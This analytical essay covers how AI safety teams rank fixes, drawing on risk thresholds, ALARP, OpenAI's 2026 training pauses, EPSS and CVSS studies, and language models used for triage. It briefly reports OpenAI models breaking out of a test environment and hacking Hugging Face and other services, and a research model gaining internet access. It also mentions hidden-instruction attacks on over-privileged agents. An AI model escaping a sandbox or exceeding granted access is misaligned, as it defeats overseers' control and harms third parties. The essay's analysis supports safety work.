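Most of these thresholds measure capability rather than risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts held at Oxford, recommends basing tiers on expected harm where the evidence allows. In its example, an 85% chance of a minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might not be.

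Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect tiers to fixes. A company could have a risk budget and choose any combination of fixes that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which encourages cheap and effective safeguards. Or a regulator could require particular fixes whatever they cost, such as protecting a model from theft. The risk budget is more flexible, but it needs figures for how much each fix reduces the risk, which are hard to get. They think requiring particular fixes might be better while those figures are poor, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

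### As low as reasonably practicable

British law takes a less absolute approach. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, traces its central test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a measure is still compulsory if its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit.

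The regulators combine this test with three zones of risk. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable, even if reducing them would be very expensive. A company may run risks in the middle, tolerable zone once they are ALARP. The legal duty still applies in the lowest, "broadly acceptable" zone, but regulators don't push for further reductions. For a member of the public, HSE's guidance sets the top of this lowest zone at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025).

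HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but its nuclear inspectors have rules of thumb. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. Suppose an engineer-week costs the company in the example $250,000, including the cost of delaying other work, and count only one year of benefits:

| Item | Cost of the fix | Expected loss removed | Cost divided by benefit |
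|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot leaks account details | $1 million | $0.8 million | 1.25 |
| B. Content filter misses one language | $0.25 million | $0.405 million | 0.62 |
| C. Agent credentials too broad | $1.25 million | $1.2 million | 1.04 |
| D. Gap in screening dangerous biology requests | $2 million | $2.5 million | 0.80 |
| E. Incident logs not kept | $0.25 million | $0.15 million | 1.67 |

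An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify only B and D. With a factor of 2, the company has to make all five fixes. It might have to do E even without a calculation, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice and doesn't let them use cost-benefit analysis to avoid it. The five fixes need 19 engineer-weeks, so the result supports adding staff but doesn't help the team decide how to use the ten weeks it has now.

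### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the two-week pause to secure its research systems.

On 7 August, tests of a different model, Astra, led to a second set of restrictions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

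OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff checked the paused workloads one at a time and moved safety and alignment research to the secured environments first. This order is sensible if that research has to produce evidence that the other work is safe before the other work can restart.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. Astra's release also slipped by several weeks.

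OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the share of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restrictions therefore took less computing power out of use than the fall in Astra work suggests, but they also slowed OpenAI's research less.

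OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Later in September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

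The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI applied it less strictly than the 2025 framework suggested. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. In August it specified new controls and stopped only the work that did not meet them. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

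### The case for setting some issues apart

Some harms leave no chance to recover. A company that leaks account details can compensate its customers and learn from the mistake, but neither may be possible after a large enough catastrophe. Expected loss counts a dollar of either harm the same. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, add that most projects have limits on how badly they can fail. A bridge collapse can kill many people but not a billion, so the bridge's builders can estimate the worst case. AI developers discuss outcomes as bad as human extinction and disagree widely about them, so no such limit is available.

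Estimates of small probabilities are also hard to trust, and a team that puts severity first doesn't need one for D. OpenAI could test whether Astra was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, but not the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. The EU code likewise invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. Severity is an estimate too, and calling a harm "plausible" is a judgement about its probability, even without a number. But experts are more likely to agree that D could be catastrophic than on how probable it is.

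Thresholds may also help a company resist commercial pressure. Caputo and colleagues expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. A manager who wants to release a product can argue that a probability is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and nobody can prove the manager wrong. If the company has published a threshold, the manager has to argue that the model hasn't crossed it or get the company to change it.

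Companies do change their published thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. But it also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but dropped that limit in April 2025. Its current framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Competition can therefore lead companies to loosen their published thresholds, but outsiders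 can at least see when this happens.

### When too many issues count as severe

If a severity label decides what gets fixed, anyone who wants an issue fixed has a reason to exaggerate its severity. Someone could easily argue, for example, that a hijacked agent with broad credentials (item C) might set off a catastrophe. If the team accepts this argument and moves C into the top band with D, C goes first because its harm is more likely. D then no longer fits in the five remaining weeks, so the team fixes C, A and B and leaves D unfixed.

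Britain's nuclear industry shows how caution can keep growing. The 2025 review found that the ALARP rule sometimes worked as a ratchet, demanding ever lower risks even where the benefit was negligible. One example is the target dose of radiation for people living near a nuclear site. Regulators took the one-in-a-million chance of death and divided it by the estimated risk per unit of radiation:

$$\frac{0.000001 \text{ per year}}{0.05 \text{ per sievert}} = 0.00002 \text{ sieverts per year} = 0.02 \text{ millisieverts per year}$$

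The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The review concluded that targets like this raise costs and often give the public no extra protection. It attributed this mainly to unclear guidance and a culture of risk aversion among both companies and regulators, and judged that the system could be highly effective if people applied it properly.

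According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the review also wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with a test of whether measures are "proportionate". Another firm, Reed Smith, says the government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. AI companies have better reasons for extra caution than nuclear engineers do, because they know much less about their risks, but their staff have the same incentive to exaggerate.

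Defenders of thresholds reply that the top category should be very small. OpenAI gives this reason for defining severe harm as starting at thousands of casualties. A high threshold makes it harder to get an ordinary issue into the category, though someone still has to reject far-fetched stories about how such an issue could lead to disaster.

### Small harms and the cost of waiting

Many modest issues can together account for more expected loss than a single severe one. Fixing eight problems like B would take eight weeks, the same as fixing D, but would remove $3.24 million of expected loss a year instead of $2.5 million. A team that always works on the most severe issue might never reach those eight problems. Fixing D only halves its probability, so D would still be in the top band afterwards and the team could keep working on it indefinitely.

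Strict rules can also prevent useful activities. The nuclear review estimates that each reactor at the Hinkley Point C power station could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but regulators can't consider this in individual decisions. The limits on Astra hinder safety more directly, since OpenAI acknowledges that they will stop some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

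Risks below a threshold can also add up across companies. If ten developers each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 1 in 100, even though each developer might consider its own risk acceptable. The EU code requires a company to consider the overall risk from its model, but Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, which no single company's threshold can control.

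Companies usually address this by reserving some capacity for ordinary issues. In the example, the team could spend eight weeks on D and keep two for B and E, even if other issues enter the top band. Deciding how much to reserve is also a ranking decision, and the team can't make it on severity alone.

### Orphan risks

AI companies never set thresholds for some harms. In July 2026, Maynard called these "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, which compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that whether a risk stays in a company's own framework depends on how measurable, severe and easy to audit it is, and on how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position.

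Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework tracked the risk that models would change people's beliefs, and rated it on a scale from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped this risk because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown. He thinks the risk returned because regulators had begun to influence the list.

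In 2025, OpenAI moved its work on persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Maynard accepts that these efforts were real but objects that they were discretionary, with no published thresholds or promised responses. OpenAI's criteria also make this kind of omission likely, because they require a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If people gradually lost trust in what they read, the damage might be great without meeting either condition.

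Lowering the threshold would bring more of these harms into the framework, but it would also fill the top category with issues that compete with the catastrophic ones. A second process with its own staff and deadlines avoids that trade-off. OpenAI's 2026 document partly does this by covering manipulation alongside the framework for catastrophic risks, though OpenAI admits that its work on manipulation is less developed. In the example, the gap in the content filter (item B) will never reach a catastrophe threshold, so the company needs to make someone responsible for fixing it and give them the week they need.

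## Do formulas rank better than people?

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about seventy years, mostly in medicine and mental health. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as how well a student would do or whether a patient would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

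*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of this kind and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formula did better in 63 of the studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. Formulas are therefore usually at least as accurate as experts, but the typical improvement is modest.

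Much of the advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated how much weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales:

$$\text{judgement} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{11}x_{11} + \text{error}$$

Here each $x$ is a patient's result on one scale, each $w$ is the weight that clinician gave it, and the error is whatever the weights don't explain. Goldberg then used the weights alone to judge new patients. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. The error must therefore have been mostly noise rather than real insight into unusual cases.

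Statisticians fitted the formulas in Meehl's studies to past outcomes, unlike most of the formulas that safety teams use. Nobody fitted a risk matrix or the risk priority number to accident records. Such formulas can still make a team more consistent, as Goldberg's did, but if the weights are wrong, the team will make the same mistake every time.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements are often excellent. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must offer reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

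A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but people who forecast political events years ahead do not. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, political experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein warn against judging an intuition by how confident the expert feels, because people can't tell from that feeling whether the intuition comes from skill.

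In the invented backlog, item A (the chatbot that leaks account details) comes closest to meeting these conditions. Leaks are fairly common, customers complain about them, and an engineer who has handled a dozen probably knows what the next one will look like. Item D, the gap in screening dangerous biology requests, meets neither condition. Staff who ranked it last would probably see no harm for years, whether or not they were right.

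Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a knack for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A safety team could mislead itself in a milder way by monitoring its highest-rated issues most closely. It would find more incidents there, which would seem to confirm its ratings.

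The same person can be good at one part of a judgement and bad at another. An engineer who attacks the company's agents all day learns within minutes whether each attack works, and presumably becomes good at predicting that. The engineer learns very little from this work about how many outsiders will try the attack or how much damage they would do. For item C, the agents with needlessly broad credentials, I would trust the engineer's estimate that hidden instructions work 5% of the time much more than their estimate of 20 attempts a year.

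Kahneman and Klein agree that formulas have a large advantage when clues are weak, because statistical analysis can find faint patterns and a formula applies them every time. But a formula shouldn't replace intuition everywhere intuition fails, because building one requires a good list of inputs, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the work, and conditions that won't soon change. Item D has no body of cases or outcomes to learn from. Item A may have both, but a new model every few months could make a formula obsolete.

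Kahneman and Klein do agree on one exercise that suits such cases, the premortem. Before committing to a plan, team members imagine that it has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. If the plan were to postpone D, this might reveal a danger that nobody wanted to raise in the meeting, but it would not determine where D belongs in the order.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

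Software security is a useful test because people can later check a ranking against what attackers did. The US agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. FIRST, which maintains the CVSS severity scores, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Each day, EPSS gives every flaw it covers a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days.

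EPSS comes from a machine learning model that FIRST trains on past attacks, including those recorded by network sensors and decoy systems. Training identifies features associated with exploitation, such as the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, online discussion of it and whether attack code is public. FIRST retrains the model regularly but does not release it or the underlying data, so outsiders can test only its predictions.

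Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can use them in an expected-loss calculation. Hellsten and colleagues convert the 30-day figure to a yearly one:

$$p_{\text{year}} = 1 - (1 - p_{30})^{365/30}$$

A 1% chance over 30 days becomes about 11% over a year. They call this naive, since it assumes that the score stays constant.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS against CVSS under a fixed budget, which is close to the problem a safety team faces. They used flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, and a separate group from the first three months of 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in CISA's catalogue. They then took the top 5% ranked by each system and counted how many CISA added to the catalogue in the next 180 days.

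| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system could pick | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% of all flaws would include two of the 40 from 2025 on average, so both systems did better than chance, and EPSS did much better. But a team that investigated every flaw on the EPSS list would have checked about 120 for each one that CISA later listed, and would still have missed 24 of the 40. Doubling the list to 10% of all flaws would have added only four more of the 40.

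The early 2026 result is weak evidence about which system is better, partly because there were only 11 flaws to catch and partly because many flaws have the same CVSS score. CVSS has at most 101 possible scores for tens of thousands of flaws. A flaw that affects a single system scores 9.8 if it gets the worst answer to all seven questions in the formula. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher than 9.8 and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8, with only 1,678 places left for them, so CVSS scores determined only about an eighth of the CVSS list.

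Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the other places with the flaws published earliest. The 241 flaws above the tie included three that CISA later listed, and the tied group included six more. Depending on which tied flaws they chose, CVSS could have caught anything from three to nine. If they had chosen at random, the average would have been:

$$3 + 1{,}678 \times \frac{6}{3{,}743} = 5.7$$

Even with the luckiest choice in 2025, CVSS would have caught far fewer flaws than the 16 that EPSS caught. In early 2026, CVSS caught four flaws because three of the four in the tied group happened to be published early in the quarter. The fourth was published on 11 March, after the places had been filled. A random choice would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS.

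The results also depend on who assigned the CVSS score. For one flaw published in December 2025, the score available after a week was 9.9. By day 30, the US government's vulnerability database had published its own rating of 8.8. Under the researchers' rules, this rating replaced the earlier score, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Meanwhile, its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638, and CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March. When the researchers excluded CVSS scores from other organisations, CVSS caught one flaw in 2025 and none in early 2026.

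Timing may matter more than the choice of system. CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30, 70 of them within a week of publication. It added fewer than half as many over the following 180 days. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked the flaws after seven days instead, EPSS caught 23 of 60 and CVSS caught 14. A team that reviews its backlog once a month will often be too late for the flaws that attackers use first, however well it ranks the rest.

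### Why another study found EPSS disappointing

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are much less favourable to EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws made every system's top 100. They also checked the EPSS histories of all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 in monthly snapshots before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. In contrast, 12 of the 13 Microsoft flaws that attackers had exploited had CVSS scores of at least 7 out of 10.

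The missing scores are a weakness, but a flaw can deserve attention with a score below 0.5. CISA later lists only about one flaw in a thousand, so a 5% chance is unusually high. The December 2025 flaw was in the EPSS top 5% after a week, with a score of only 0.035. CVSS flagged 12 of the 13 exploited flaws partly because it put more than half of the 600 flaws in its top three bands, which is too many for a team with time for only 5% of its backlog.

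Koscinski and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Every pair of different systems scored between −0.01 and 0.03. These scores probably overstate the disagreement, because the researchers divided each scale into equal bands and EPSS scores are mostly very low. Two systems could rank flaws in a similar order and still place nearly all of them in different bands. When they compared the rankings directly, the researchers found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS.

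Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores because the scoring systems measure different things, and an average could add to the confusion. They suggest that organisations interpret the scores using what they know about their own systems.

One answer about an organisation's own systems can greatly change the results of SSVC, the decision tree. The user rates how much a flaw would affect the organisation's mission and the public. SSVC put none of the 13 exploited flaws in its most urgent category when the researchers gave every flaw the lowest rating, and all 13 when they gave the highest.

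### Raters who disagree with themselves

People may answer a formula's questions inconsistently, even though the formula always applies the same weights. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. The biggest problem was a question called scope, which asks whether a flaw can cause damage beyond the system that contains it. For every flaw where the researchers checked this answer, about 60% said no and 40% said yes.

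The scope question can change a flaw's priority. Item A scored 6.5 in the earlier CVSS example, which assumed that the damage stays within one system. If the rater treats customers' account records as a separate system, CVSS uses a different formula and the score becomes 7.7. This raises the flaw from medium to high without any new information about it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity label. The share who changed their label ranged from about a third to more than half, depending on the flaw. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen flaws and questions that experts found difficult, so ordinary ratings are probably more stable than this. But the flaws were of common types, and most participants said they often rated similar ones.

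Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, although about 30% of participants had never read it. At least one participant worked backwards from intuition, choosing a plainly wrong answer because it gave the low score that seemed right.

Most participants knew that scores varied between raters and still found CVSS useful, partly because it gives people a common way to communicate severity. This is a reasonable case for using CVSS to discuss severity, but it doesn't help a team that uses small differences in score to decide what to fix.

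### Language models as triagers

Language models can read far more reports than people can, so they are an obvious choice for a first pass through a large backlog. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 384 software flaws. The models answered SSVC's questions, and the researchers used those answers to follow the decision tree to an action. They tried 12 prompt wordings and three imaginary organisations (such as a power plant and a leisure centre), and ran each combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

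The resulting actions barely agreed with those based on CISA's own answers, with a kappa between 0.06 and 0.10 in the power plant scenario. All four models tended to overstate the risk, and three produced more false alarms than correct recommendations. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1, most of which the researchers chose because they were cheap. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to their performance.

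Newer models may still overrate the severity of flaws, but the evidence is easy to misread. In Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, human reviewers judged that only about two-thirds of the real flaws the AI had rated high or critical were that severe. Part of this gap would appear even if the model had no bias, because reviewers who check only the highest ratings will find the model's overestimates and miss its underestimates. To measure bias, they would also need to check a random sample of the flaws that the model rated low.

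*Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tests eight language models on 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, explains why the direction of errors matters. Random errors in both directions gradually make a ranking worse, whereas systematic inflation can reorder the queue without anyone noticing. If a model inflated every score equally, the order would stay the same, though more issues would cross any fixed threshold. The order changes when inflation depends on how a report is worded. Bounty reports often use phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution", which sound urgent whether or not the attack is realistic. In the invented backlog, a model might rate D's "dangerous biology requests" as more urgent than E's missing logs because of the wording alone.

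A team can test for this with little effort by rewriting old reports in flat language, giving the model both versions and checking whether the ranking changes. It can also submit the same report several times to see whether the model gives inconsistent answers, as Wunder's participants did.

Many other researchers train or prompt language models to predict a flaw's CVSS score from its description. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that simple methods based on word frequencies can beat larger models that get only a general prompt, perhaps because the descriptions follow standard patterns. In an industrial case study, *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), medium-sized models that a company can run on its own computers performed nearly as well as cloud-based ones. This helps companies that don't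 want to send details of unfixed flaws to an outside provider. However, a model that predicted CVSS scores perfectly would also reproduce the enormous tie at 9.8.

Memorisation is another problem, because a model's training data may include the fact that attackers exploited a well-known flaw. The model is then repeating the answer instead of predicting it. In Al Haddad's test, the models did best on the question of whether exploitation was already happening. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. It recommends training on older flaws and testing on newer ones, and judging models by how well they rank flaws compared with the methods teams already use. It also calls for a study of whether a model's explanations change analysts' decisions.

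Such a study would be useful because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An AI company has another reason to be careful if it uses its own model to rank reports about that model, because whatever causes a problem in the model could also cause the model to underrate it.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

None of the software studies directly compares people with formulas. CVSS combines human answers using weights that experts designed, while FIRST fits EPSS to data on past attacks. The 2025 result is therefore evidence for learning from outcomes. An AI company can do this only for harms that happen often enough to leave a record.

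For some items, an AI company could make a start with its records of what users type and what its agents do, which are roughly equivalent to FIRST's sensors. It could use them to estimate how often people try a known jailbreak or how often the content filter misses a language (item B). If staff also recorded their prediction for each issue and what later happened, the company could check whether a formula predicted better than they did. Public data are less promising, because the few hundred incidents a year in the AI Incident Database cover many kinds of failure.

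Even a perfect version of EPSS for AI would not be enough, because it would predict how likely a harm is, not how bad it would be. If the team with the invented backlog knew every probability exactly and ranked by probability alone, the order would be B, A, E, C, D. The team would fix B, A and E in six weeks, and neither C nor D would fit in the remaining four. These fixes would remove $1.355 million of expected loss a year, compared with $3.055 million for B, D and E. The experts who chose A, C and E by discussion removed $2.15 million, which is more than ranking by exact probabilities would remove.

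Electricity networks have the same problem. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. They note that flaws in substation equipment get very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from them. A utility that fixed flaws in order of EPSS score might leave this equipment until last, even though attackers could use it to cause a blackout.

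The findings about ties and inconsistent raters carry over more easily, since they don't depend on what the issues are. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks has five levels, so in a backlog of 100 jailbreaks at least 20 must share a level. A team that uses the scale needs a rule for ordering jailbreaks at the same level, and even a default such as "oldest first" affects safety, whether or not anyone intended it to. Raters are also likely to disagree at least as much about AI issues as about software issues, for which they have had detailed definitions and worked examples for years.

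Several people can reduce the random part of this disagreement by rating an issue separately before they discuss it. If their errors are independent, the average of four estimates has half the typical random error of one. This would help with A, B and perhaps C, where people start from similar evidence and make different mistakes. For D, four experts may share a wrong assumption, and averaging their estimates would not remove that error.

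## Can rare catastrophes be estimated well enough to rank?

Fixing item D, the gap in screening dangerous biology requests, would take most of the team's budget, and the team knows less about it than about any other item. Experts in a meeting may overlook it, a risk matrix doesn't show how large the loss would be, and severity-first rules leave out its probability. Expected loss includes both the size of the loss and its probability, but a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the result.

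### Measuring the bad years

Expected loss treats $5 billion lost once in a thousand years as equal to $5 million lost every year. A company that would go bankrupt in the first case and barely notice the second may want a measure of how bad its worst years could be. Two are common. Value at risk is the loss that marks the start of the worst 1% of years, or of some other share. The worst-case average is the mean loss across those years. For the invented backlog, assuming that the five harms are independent, the figures are:

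| Yearly measure | No fixes | D fixed | C fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $8.75 million | $6.25 million | $7.55 million |
| Loss at the start of the worst 1% of years | $42.5 million | $42.5 million | $42.5 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $540 million | $290 million | $540 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $141 million | $91 million | $119 million |

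D has no effect on value at risk. Item C, the over-broad agent credentials, causes its $40 million loss in 5% of years, while D causes its loss in only 0.1%. The worst 1% of years therefore starts at a loss of $42.5 million, the total when A, B and C all happen, and that figure would be the same even if D cost $5 trillion.

The worst-case average does include D. In 100,000 years, the worst 1% is 1,000 years. D happens in 100 of them, at about $5 billion each, and the other 900 years lose about $43 million each:

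$$\frac{100 \times 5{,}004 + 900 \times 43}{1{,}000} \approx 540 \text{ million dollars}$$

Fixing D halves the number of years costing $5 billion, which reduces the average to about $290 million. Fixing C hardly changes the average, because C would still happen in 2,000 of the 100,000 years, more than enough to fill the 900 places.

These results depend on what share of years the company counts as the worst. Across the worst 5% of years, fixing C would reduce the average loss by $22 million. For the worst 3%, it would reduce the value at risk from $41.5 million to $3.5 million. The data don't show which share is right, so the company has to decide how much it minds a very bad year. California's electric utilities face a similar choice when they rank work to prevent wildfires.

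A company can also combine the two concerns by giving extra weight to losses in the worst years. If it gave double weight to each dollar lost in the worst 1% of years, D's break-even probability (above which D is worth funding) would about halve, from 0.00074 to 0.00037. But the worst-case average depends on D's probability just as much as expected loss does.

### When experts disagree a thousandfold

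Suppose the company asks several experts for D's yearly probability and their answers range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. At the lowest estimate, fixing D removes $25,000 of expected loss a year, or about $3,000 per engineer-week, which ranks it last, far below every other item. At the highest, it removes $25 million a year, or about $3.1 million per engineer-week, which ranks it first, at nearly eight times the figure for B, the next best.

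There is more than one reasonable way to average the answers, and the choice can change whether D is funded now. Say four experts answer 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The ordinary mean is 0.0028, almost all of it from the highest answer, and it supports funding D. The geometric mean, which averages the number of zeros, is 0.0003, and it supports leaving D until later. The ordinary mean is right if each expert is equally likely to be correct, while the geometric mean makes more sense if they all have the same evidence and differ mainly through random error on a logarithmic scale. A team seldom knows which case applies to its experts.

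### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Even 50 years of the company's own records would not give a good estimate of its true average loss, which is $8.75 million a year. There is a 95% chance that D never happens in that time, in which case the recorded losses will average about $3.75 million a year, less than half the true figure. If D happens once, they will average about $104 million a year.

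The example has only five possible harms. In practice, a single kind of harm can vary enormously in size, and statisticians describe a distribution as heavy-tailed when very large losses are not rare enough to ignore. The standard example is a power law:

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest loss, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. With $\alpha = 1$, a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely, at every size.

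If $\alpha$ is 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents account for about 66% of expected loss. For the exponential, a common thin-tailed distribution, the figure is about 6%. A company with 50 past incidents has a 60% chance of having seen none from that worst 1%. Its average loss would then be based only on incidents that account for about a third of expected loss. Most short records contain too few large losses and so make the risk look smaller than it is.

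This can affect items that seem well understood. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette studied how many people's personal data each breach exposed and found a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest instead fitted a log-normal distribution to breach sizes, which is also heavy-tailed but makes extreme breaches less likely. The backlog lists a single loss figure of $2 million for item A, the chatbot that leaks account details. If that figure is an average of past leaks, the real expected loss could be much higher, and A might deserve a higher rank.

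### How injury rates hid the danger at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the risk of a major accident.

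Most workplace injuries come from frequent events such as falls and strains. A refinery can reduce these injuries with training, handrails and protective equipment, but those measures do not repair a faulty level gauge on a tower. A separate panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, meaning the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

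The Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, which were better evidence of the danger than the injury rate. None had led to a disaster on this scale, so they added little or nothing to that rate, but they showed that the first steps towards an explosion were common.

An AI company that judged its safety by counting incidents could make the same mistake. The backlog would produce about 1.75 incidents a year on average, and D accounts for less than 0.1% of them but 57% of the expected loss. A team could halve its incident count by fixing A and B and still leave most of the risk in place. Counting the dangerous biology requests that got past the screening, including those that caused no harm, would be closer to counting the refinery's releases.

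### Weitzman's argument that expected loss may be infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that heavy tails may leave some catastrophes with no finite expected loss, in which case nobody can use expected loss to compare policies.

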